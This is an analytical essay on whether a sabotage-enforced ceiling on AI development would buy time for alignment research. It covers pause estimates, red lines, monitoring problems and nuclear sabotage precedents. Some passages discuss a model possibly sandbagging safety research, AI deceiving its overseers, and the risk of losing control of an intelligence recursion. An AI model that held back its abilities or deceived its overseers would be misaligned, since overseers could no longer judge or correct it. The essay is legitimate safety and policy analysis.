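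The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

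The Rundown AI also reported that, by Anthropic's figures, the company's AI, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the figure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at results instead and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment to draw on, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

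Most of this AI labour goes into making AI more capable, so it shortens the window. At 1.9 times the old pace, a window that would have lasted 12 months lasts about 6.3. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has made alignment research only 1.2 times as fast. The window then contains about 7.6 months of alignment work at the old rate, instead of 12. This is also the strongest argument for a ceiling, because if fear of sabotage blocked the faster capabilities research but not the faster alignment research, existing AI labour would be a clear gain for safety.

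### Can AI do alignment research in particular?

AI already does a lot of routine work for alignment researchers. Carlsmith mentions systems that grade other models' answers during training, watch their written reasoning for signs of cheating, and label the parts of a neural network by what they seem to do. An AI that could come up with a research question, test it and draw the right conclusion would have to be much more capable.

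Evidence about that kind of AI is much thinner than the evidence on AI research in general, and the clearest finding from 2026 is discouraging. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This is one result about a model that already has a successor, so it is weak evidence about the best systems available. The reason a model underperforms matters more than its score, because more training may give it a skill it lacks. It is a worse problem if the model has the skill and holds back, since its overseers may never learn what it could have done. More time under a ceiling would not by itself make such a model cooperate.

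Carlsmith thinks progress will depend largely on how well people can check the work. He divides research into three groups. In the first, success means raising a number that anyone can check. In the second, which is like normal science, experiments gradually show who is right. In the third, which he calls conceptual research, people can do little to check an idea except think about it.

Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part, because people have a good record of judging normal science. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, partly because human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. Experts also usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get the work right, and they may not have that evidence about an AI. His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better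 ways of checking everything else, including ways to detect AI systems that deceive their overseers.

This argument isn't based on measurement, but events in mathematics show how much work checking can be. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Those mistakes were found within a day, but conceptual alignment research often has no proof to check, so a mistake could survive much longer and other work could build on it.

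If checking is the bottleneck, calendar time matters more than the toy model implies. Doubling the number of AI researchers does not help much when a small group of people has to read everything they produce, but an extra year gives that group more time to read. Carlsmith lists other shortages that time could ease: alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and getting AI to do any particular job well takes a lot of tedious, job-specific work.

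### A six-week pause worth two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters tried to estimate how much time the company had gained.

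Six weeks is the nominal delay, the length of time for which an activity stops. The effective delay is how much later dangerous AI arrives as a result. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cited an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group's model put the median effective delay at two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the nominal one. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effective delay is so much shorter because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, then use what they find in the next training run.

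Other proposals would slow the research itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026; ASI means superintelligence) estimates the effects of both waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research.

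| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
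| 15% cap on capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are not independent, because Lifland, Larsen and Dean all write for the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. If the model is wrong about how much research depends on the newest AI, several of the estimates are wrong too. But even without a model, it is plausible that delaying one training run is much easier than delaying a whole field of research.

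If rivals have to enforce the ceiling, the sabotage that delays AI most may also do the most harm to alignment research. Sabotaging a single training run would resemble Anthropic's pause in leaving most alignment labour intact, but it might delay AI by only days. Sabotaging the computing power behind all of a company's research would delay AI for longer, but alignment researchers need that computing power too.

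Anthropic's staff can spend all six weeks of the pause on security and alignment, even if the effective delay to dangerous AI is only three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post read Amodei's essay as saying that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Another suspected that Anthropic might have just finished training some models, in which case the pause could be an ordinary gap in its schedule.

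Experts disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued for slowing down so that risk prevention could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI speeding up safety research. Halving the rate of progress in the toy model adds one year, the low end of Amodei's range. The firm ceiling has a 67% chance of lasting two years and a 14% chance of lasting ten.

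### Who would spend the time on alignment?

Fear of sabotage gives governments no reason to fund alignment research, so the AI labour may go elsewhere. If governments moved half of the AI labour working on alignment to cyber defence or military planning, a window twice as long would produce no more alignment work than before. Carlsmith considers underinvestment a very serious danger even once AI can do excellent alignment research.

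An example from Larsen and Dean shows why a policy that chooses where labour goes has an advantage over sabotage, which can take computing power away from a dangerous project but cannot give any to a useful one. They imagine a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research and 4% to other research, which includes safety. Their policy would cut the 64% to 19% and raise the 4% to 11%. If sabotage instead destroyed computing power evenly until capabilities research was down to the same 19% of the original total, other research would be left with about 1.2%, roughly a ninth of what it gets under their policy.

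A ceiling maintained by the threat of sabotage is better for alignment research than one maintained by actual attacks, because the chips survive. If companies gave up their largest training runs, they would have spare computing power, and some of it might go to alignment. They would have a commercial reason to fix the faults that customers notice in existing models, but much less reason to study whether a far more capable system would deceive its developers. The ceiling is supposed to give people time to prepare for that kind of system.

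This is less of a problem for companies that want to slow down for the sake of safety. Anthropic chose to pause in order to work on alignment and security. States under a ceiling would need a separate reason to use the time that way, which they might have if their own scientists persuaded them that they could lose control of AI.

### An alignment laboratory could look like a recursion

Even a government that wanted to use the time for alignment research might be afraid to, because automating that research on a large scale may look very much like an intelligence recursion, the main example of a red line.

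In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a recursion could start when a developer builds one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies of it. Carlsmith hopes for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and much faster. In either case, an outside observer would see data centres full of AIs writing code and running experiments on AI models. A rival would plausibly confuse the two, though this is an inference from these descriptions.

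The skills needed for safety and capabilities research also overlap. Carlsmith thinks AI good enough to transform safety work could probably drive rapid progress in capabilities if somebody used it for that. A rival would therefore have to worry about what the laboratory could do next month, even if its work today was harmless.

A state could try to reassure its rivals by keeping people in charge. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a recursion from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. But human supervision may be hard to see from outside. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which AI does alignment research without waiting for approval, while people evaluate the work as it comes out and step in only if they find a problem. Such supervision could be real and still leave few signs that a foreign intelligence agency could check.

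Alignment research can also be separated from capabilities research by its purpose. Anthropic does this in its 14-day waiting period, according to a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). During the 14 days, the company will not use a new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but it can still use the model for alignment research. Häggström finds the period absurdly short, but a company can sensibly apply the distinction to itself because its managers know what they have asked their AI to do, which a rival state does not know.

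Choosing a red line is awkward for the same reason. If rivals forbid any AI that can do research at the level of the best experts, they also forbid the most useful alignment researchers. If they forbid only certain uses of such AI, they allow alignment research but have to find out what thousands of AI systems are working on. A cautious government might keep its alignment programme small enough not to alarm anyone, and little automated alignment research would then get done in the years the ceiling provides.

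### Problems that appear only in stronger systems

Some of the most important alignment problems may not exist yet. If a system is too weak to deceive its overseers, researchers cannot use it to test whether a method would catch a system that deceives well. If a fifth of the problems appear only above the ceiling, researchers cannot study that fifth directly, however long development stays below it.

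Hendrycks and colleagues hold a strong version of this view. They call controlling a recursion a "wicked" problem, one that is open-ended, has no clear test of success, and can produce new difficulties with every attempt to solve it. They do not think it is a technical puzzle that researchers can solve in advance. They compare it to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. The AI systems would keep changing, so people would have to keep changing the safeguards.

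They also point out that nobody can rehearse the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking the disaster the rehearsal is meant to prevent. Engineers usually learn by building something, watching it fail and trying again, but here a failure could be permanent. In 2025, they thought that anyone who started a full-speed recursion would very likely lose control of it, even with the best safeguards then available.

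Carlsmith's partial answer is that researchers under the ceiling need only make AI researchers of roughly human-expert level that people can trust, and can then use their help to work out how to align superintelligence. Building those AI researchers is at least no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is much easier. If even they cannot solve the problem, alignment research could provide evidence of that before anyone goes past the ceiling, and give governments a reason to stay under it.

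His answer is partly compatible with the view of Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, and that safeguards for current AI are not reliable enough even for that. Researchers could improve those safeguards under a ceiling, because the systems they need to study already exist. But that would not finish the work, because somebody would still have to supervise each stronger generation as it arrived. The time gained under the ceiling would help with those later generations only if states also agreed to build them slowly.

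## Can rivals tell when the red line is being crossed?

Fear of sabotage can hold a government back only if the government knows roughly what would provoke an attack, and its rivals can carry out the threat only if they notice the provocation. David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern this red line. A state must be unable to reach the dangerous capability without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and tell the state where it is. Meeting all three conditions at once is difficult with AI. A line close to the danger is easy to justify but hard to monitor, and moving it to where rivals could easily monitor it would make it cover a lot of harmless work.

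### Where to put the line

The main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that rivals who wait until a developer deploys AI capable of one are waiting until the last possible moment. The breakout time, meaning the time a state needs to get from permitted AI activity to decisive capability, would be extremely short. His example of permitted activity is autonomous software development. A company that already runs thousands of AI programmers could have them develop their own successors without building anything new.

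Rivals could draw the line earlier, at any AI that would make a recursion possible, but this is difficult because AI capabilities are so general. Systems that are better at programming tend to be better at AI research, so the line would have to cover ordinary commercial products. Capabilities are also hard to predict. Abecassis points out that developers have not been able to forecast how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and a foreign government would have to make the same forecast with much less information.

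A model can also become more capable after its main training. Developers can train it further for particular tasks, or give it better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long job in steps. Tests therefore show only the minimum a model can do. A project could pass an inspection and cross the red line a few months later with the same underlying model.

### The problem of small steps

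Wildeford and Delaney, and also Abecassis, describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which an aggressor gets what it wants through a series of steps, each too small to fight over. Abecassis says the problem is familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan. AI research is also being automated in small steps. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks doubled between March and October, and it would be hard to say in which month a rival should have attacked.

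Better measurement does not fully solve this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a company's research today, and the multiple grows by 5% a month. It will reach 3.6 after a year, about 6.5 after two years, and ten after 33 months. No month looks very different from the one before. If a rival's estimate is a third too low, it is more than eight months out of date.

Setting a number in advance may not help either, as Anthropic's experience suggests. The company has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double.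 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR (2026) had already found fault with an earlier Anthropic report in May. It thought the company's survey of how people used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. It also thought the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research earlier than the stage the company was worried about. Anthropic had chosen its own threshold and invited METR to look. Two hostile governments would find it harder to agree on whether one had crossed a line the other had drawn.

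### Four problems of observation

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that even a well-chosen red line is useless if rivals cannot see what is happening near it. Governments would most obviously watch computing power, chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and those are much harder to spot.

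Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that American intelligence agencies had not properly warned them.

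A rival that counted only chips would miss progress that came from better data and better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using various combinations of published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a data centre in 2025 could do the work of about 44 identical ones using the methods and data of 2019. The experiments were small and used fairly easy tests, so the figure may not hold for the largest models.

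R1 is better evidence that a rival can catch up cheaply than that it can secretly pull ahead. A recursion with thousands of AI researchers would need a lot of hardware to run them and their experiments, so rivals should learn more from its hardware than they did from R1's.

The next problem Arnold raises is that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals have worked out what happened. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Spies could not keep up with that, and neither could a government deciding whether to start a conflict.

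Frontier AI development is also spread across many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States and several more in allied European countries, many of them with more than one site. He thinks monitoring is easier for China for now, because security at Western laboratories is lax and open societies are easier to spy on. The leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and are probably much harder to infiltrate, although outsiders can examine the models these firms release openly.

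Watching more laboratories also produces more false alarms. Suppose Chinese intelligence has only a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a given American laboratory has crossed the line. If it watches 12 laboratories and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

Finally, the spying itself can cause trouble. Arnold notes that botched spy missions nearly led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War, even though the two sides tacitly tolerated some espionage. An agent who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the methods for getting there, and the laboratory's government cannot easily tell whether the agent came to monitor or to steal. States also have a reason to spread false information that understates their progress. A rival that discovers the deception will put less trust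 in even accurate signs of restraint.

### What each mistake would cost

A state that watches a rival's project can be wrong in two ways, and the costs are very different.

| | The rival is crossing the line | The rival is not crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| The state sabotages the project | True alarm: the project may stop, but the rival may retaliate | False alarm: the state wrecks a harmless project and may start a conflict for nothing |
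| The state holds back | Missed alarm: the rival may gain decisive capability, or lose control of its AI | Correct restraint: both states stay below the ceiling |

Arnold gives an example of each mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would get superintelligence first. Automated alignment research could easily set off a false alarm too, because it would look much like a recursion.

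How sure a government needs to be before it acts depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Let *M* be the cost of a missed alarm and *F* the cost of a false one, each compared with responding correctly. If the government puts the chance of a crossing at *p*, sabotage has the lower expected cost when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed crossing are equally bad, the government should act only when a crossing is more likely than not. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad, the government should act whenever the probability of a crossing is above 10%, even if the rival is probably innocent. Leaders who believe that superintelligence threatens their country's survival will put *M*, the harm from a missed crossing, very high. Fear of nuclear war also raises *F*, the harm from a false alarm, which is the main reason to hope that they would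 wait for better evidence.

False alarms also weaken the threat, because a state has less reason to stay below the line if it expects to be sabotaged anyway. Suppose rivals sabotage 80% of the projects that cross the line and 10% of those that don't. Crossing then raises the risk of sabotage by 70 percentage points. If poor intelligence changes those figures to 60% and 40%, crossing raises the risk by only 20 points.

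### Threats that depend on the transparency they are meant to win

Inspections would reduce both kinds of mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to monitor the red line before it can credibly threaten to punish anyone for crossing it, but it would get the means of monitoring only after the threat had worked.

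As a way out, he describes states threatening targets they can already find, such as harmless AI projects or things unrelated to AI. This seems unprecedented to him, and he expects governments to resist the blackmail. They would also have a motive to cheat, so he thinks any transparency won this way would need the utmost scrutiny.

States may be able to break the circle gradually. A state could make a rough threat based on partial intelligence, then use any access it gained to make a more precise one. But the first threat's credibility would depend on espionage alone, and a rival that knew how little the state had learned might defy it.

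Abecassis would rather move the red line to something much easier to monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. These could include help with alignment, because a line low enough to monitor easily may be below the alignment window.

### Does deterrence need a precise line?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence means shaping a rival's sense of risk, and that a precise line is only one way to do it. They agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but note that laws often use deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people, whereas tax law, which avoids such words, is particularly fragile. States could begin with an ambiguous line and clarify it by discussing specific developments with each other.

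This answers the third condition, which concerns communication, well, but it helps less with the second. When a state leaves its response to a cyberattack on its power grid ambiguous, everybody can at least see that the power is out. Under MAIM, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. A court deciding what was reasonable also hears evidence from both parties, and no court would do this for rival AI powers.

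Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proves wrong, they think the same transparency measures could support an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. However, rivals can't respond until they notice the recursion. If a recursion takes eight months and rivals need five to detect it and two to agree on a response, they have one month left to stop it.

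As a last resort, a state could use early, limited sabotage to show a rival where the line is. This could work if the attack is open, but if it is covert, the developers may blame the damage on a bug or an unlucky training run and carry on. The first state to cross the line would also learn where it is only by being attacked.

### A sudden change that became public nine months later

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which seems to be just the information a rival would want. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February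 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI revealed this change itself, by publishing the figures about nine months after the change began. Rivals did not discover it, even though a change this abrupt looks like an exception to the problem of small steps. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Companies would have much less reason to publish such figures if a foreign government might treat them as grounds for sabotage.

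It is also unclear what the figures mean. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests an explanation in which AI has not taken over research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. gw's explanation is that the company solved its problems, applied a backlog of mostly human research and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks it is the leading explanation. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample was small.

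METR's estimate has also become less exact. By early December, METR put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two indexes of model capabilities, one of them METR's own, showed no matching change in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, so test results and loss need not change together.

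A large advance can also leave pretraining loss unchanged. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A rival that watched only the loss would have missed most of that improvement.

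### How much an insider could tell

METR had a much closer view of Anthropic than a foreign government could count on. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

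METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR had to redact had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. The problem may be growing, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

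A red line at automated research depends on what caused the acceleration, which is also in dispute. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests, in a thread begun in 2024 called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced them, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. A rival could therefore see either a company moving towards a recursion or one catching up, depending on which explanation it accepted.

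### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can still learn a good deal from the models that companies release. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth, a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. These methods can detect a lasting change of pace, but only in released models, and a state attempting a recursion would have strong reason not to release its best ones.

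Data centres are harder to hide. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images and public records. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the building can use, which limits how many chips it can run. A 500-megawatt site can run at most 250,000 chips if each chip takes 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

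Satellite images do not show what the chips are doing. If a recursion used 10,000 AI researchers and each needed eight chips, they would take up 80,000 chips, about a third of the site. From above, the site would look the same as if those chips were answering customers' questions. Electricity records might give a clue, because customers' demand rises and falls during the day, but an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work.

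Satellites are therefore better suited to monitoring a red line based on the size of a project than one based on how developers use their AI. To enforce a ban on recursion, which is a rule about use, rivals would need information from inside the data centre. They would have to steal it unless the builder let inspectors in.

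## Would sabotage stop an AI project or only delay it?

Detecting that a rival has crossed the red line is of little use to a government that cannot do much about it. In its basic form, MAIM is deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Leaders have a good reason not to start a project if they expect sabotage to end it, but they will accept sabotage as a routine part of research if they expect to lose only a few weeks now and then.

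### What an attack takes and what it leaves

People who think AI projects are fragile emphasise the hardware, which is hard to replace, while people who think the projects would recover from sabotage emphasise the information, which is easy to copy.

The hardware sits in a few very large buildings. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a single facility holds a great deal of value and that losing one could quickly put a country at a disadvantage. States can reinforce their data centres, put them underground or defend them against air attack, but Brookings notes that these measures are costly and might not withstand a long campaign of cheap drone attacks or the loss of outside power. Replacing a site is also slow. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) compares the power needs of one 100-megawatt AI data centre to those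 of Dayton, Ohio, and describes how materials, supply chains and construction times limit the speed of building.

The information is much harder to destroy. Abecassis notes that developers who discover interference with a training run can go back to the last good saved version, so they may lose the work done since then but not the whole project. An attack on the hardware itself would have to reach machines of different designs, in different places, run by different organisations, and the defenders would probably notice before it reached most of the machines. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre and move its training elsewhere in the meantime.

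| Category of sabotage | What the project loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Covert interference with training | Recent work, and some trust in its results | Saved versions, hardware, methods, staff |
| Destructive cyberattack | Some hardware and the time to repair it | Unaffected sites, saved versions, methods, staff |
| Physical strikes | Buildings and chips at the sites attacked | Other sites, copies stored elsewhere, methods, most staff |
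| Blocking the chip supply | Future growth and replacements | Everything it already has |

Hendrycks and colleagues think developers may not notice covert interference, but Abecassis thinks they plausibly would, because they track a model's performance closely throughout its main training. Both could be right about different attacks, since developers are likely to notice interference that ruins a model but may miss slighter interference, which probably does less damage. A state that wants to stop a project for good would therefore have to rely on more visible kinds of sabotage, which are also the most likely to bring retaliation.

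Blocking the chip supply makes every other loss last longer, though it causes no immediate loss itself. A company that can order new chips after an attack loses money and several months, but under a blockade it can't replace them until the blockade ends.

Abecassis also has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in a crisis. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides but didn't stop either one. He had not yet encountered a scenario in which unrestricted cyberwarfare, or even physical strikes, could stop AI development.

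This is weak evidence, and he says that the sample is limited. In such an exercise, the rules or the organisers determine how much damage an attack does, so the result may just reflect what the designers already believed. Players also don't have to find real replacement chips.

### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

States have sabotaged one another's nuclear programmes several times, and these attacks are better evidence about delay than any game.

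In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. There is no agreed estimate of how long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Defenders of the strike note that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War found a much larger effort than foreign intelligence agencies had known about. If she is right, the strike may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb at all.

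Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. MIRI's essay estimates that it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In June 2012, David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), by Ivanka Barzashka, argues that Iran's enrichment capacity grew while the worm was supposed to be destroying it, and that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities. Iran also moved some enrichment to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but Stuxnet can't be the whole reason, because Iran had started building Fordow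 before the worm became public.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In early July, the Pentagon said it was one to two years. The delay was hard to estimate partly because Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and nobody outside the country could confirm where it was after the strikes. The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor, because Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. Iran kept building at a deeply buried site near Natanz, but its programme does not seem to have sped up. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in October 2025 that Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium.

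The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, eight months after the 2025 strikes, so it is impossible to know how long the delay from the first strikes would have lasted on its own. The second attack also suggests that enforcement by sabotage might involve repeated strikes.

The most optimistic estimates are that Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes each delayed Iran's nuclear program by about two years, and the pessimistic ones are that they barely delayed it. Two years is disappointing for someone trying to keep a country from ever getting a bomb, but it could be valuable for alignment research, since Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger from AI. The nuclear cases are therefore strong evidence against a permanent ceiling on AI development, but weaker evidence against sabotage buying some time.

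An AI project may recover from sabotage more easily than a uranium enrichment program, but the delay may also do it more harm. Enriching uranium takes a certain amount of physical work however clever the engineers are, while AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han found between 2019 and 2025 came at a steady pace, a project that lost two years would need only a little over a quarter of its original chips to get back to where it was. But a frontier AI project has to keep up with its rivals, so after a two-year delay it might no longer have a lead worth protecting, whereas Iran's bomb would be just as useful two years late.

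### Data centres under attack

Iran responded to the February 2026 attack with missiles and drones, and some of them hit data centres. On 1 March it damaged three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later.

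AWS divides each region into zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which standard recovery plans did not allow for. A war can easily cause simultaneous failures that would be very unlikely in peacetime, so a company's ordinary backups are a poor guide to how well it would survive sabotage.

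The estimates of the damage grew over time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that on 3 March AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. Further strikes followed, and in a later notice, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, the company said it expected restoring normal operations to take several months. Markovic reports that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two zones there and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

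Most customers were without service for much less time. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several others were soon running again after moving to AWS sites elsewhere, although the bank ADCB's app was still down. EnterpriseAM also lost its own website, so it moved to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from copies in its office. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had resumed operations in other regions by September.

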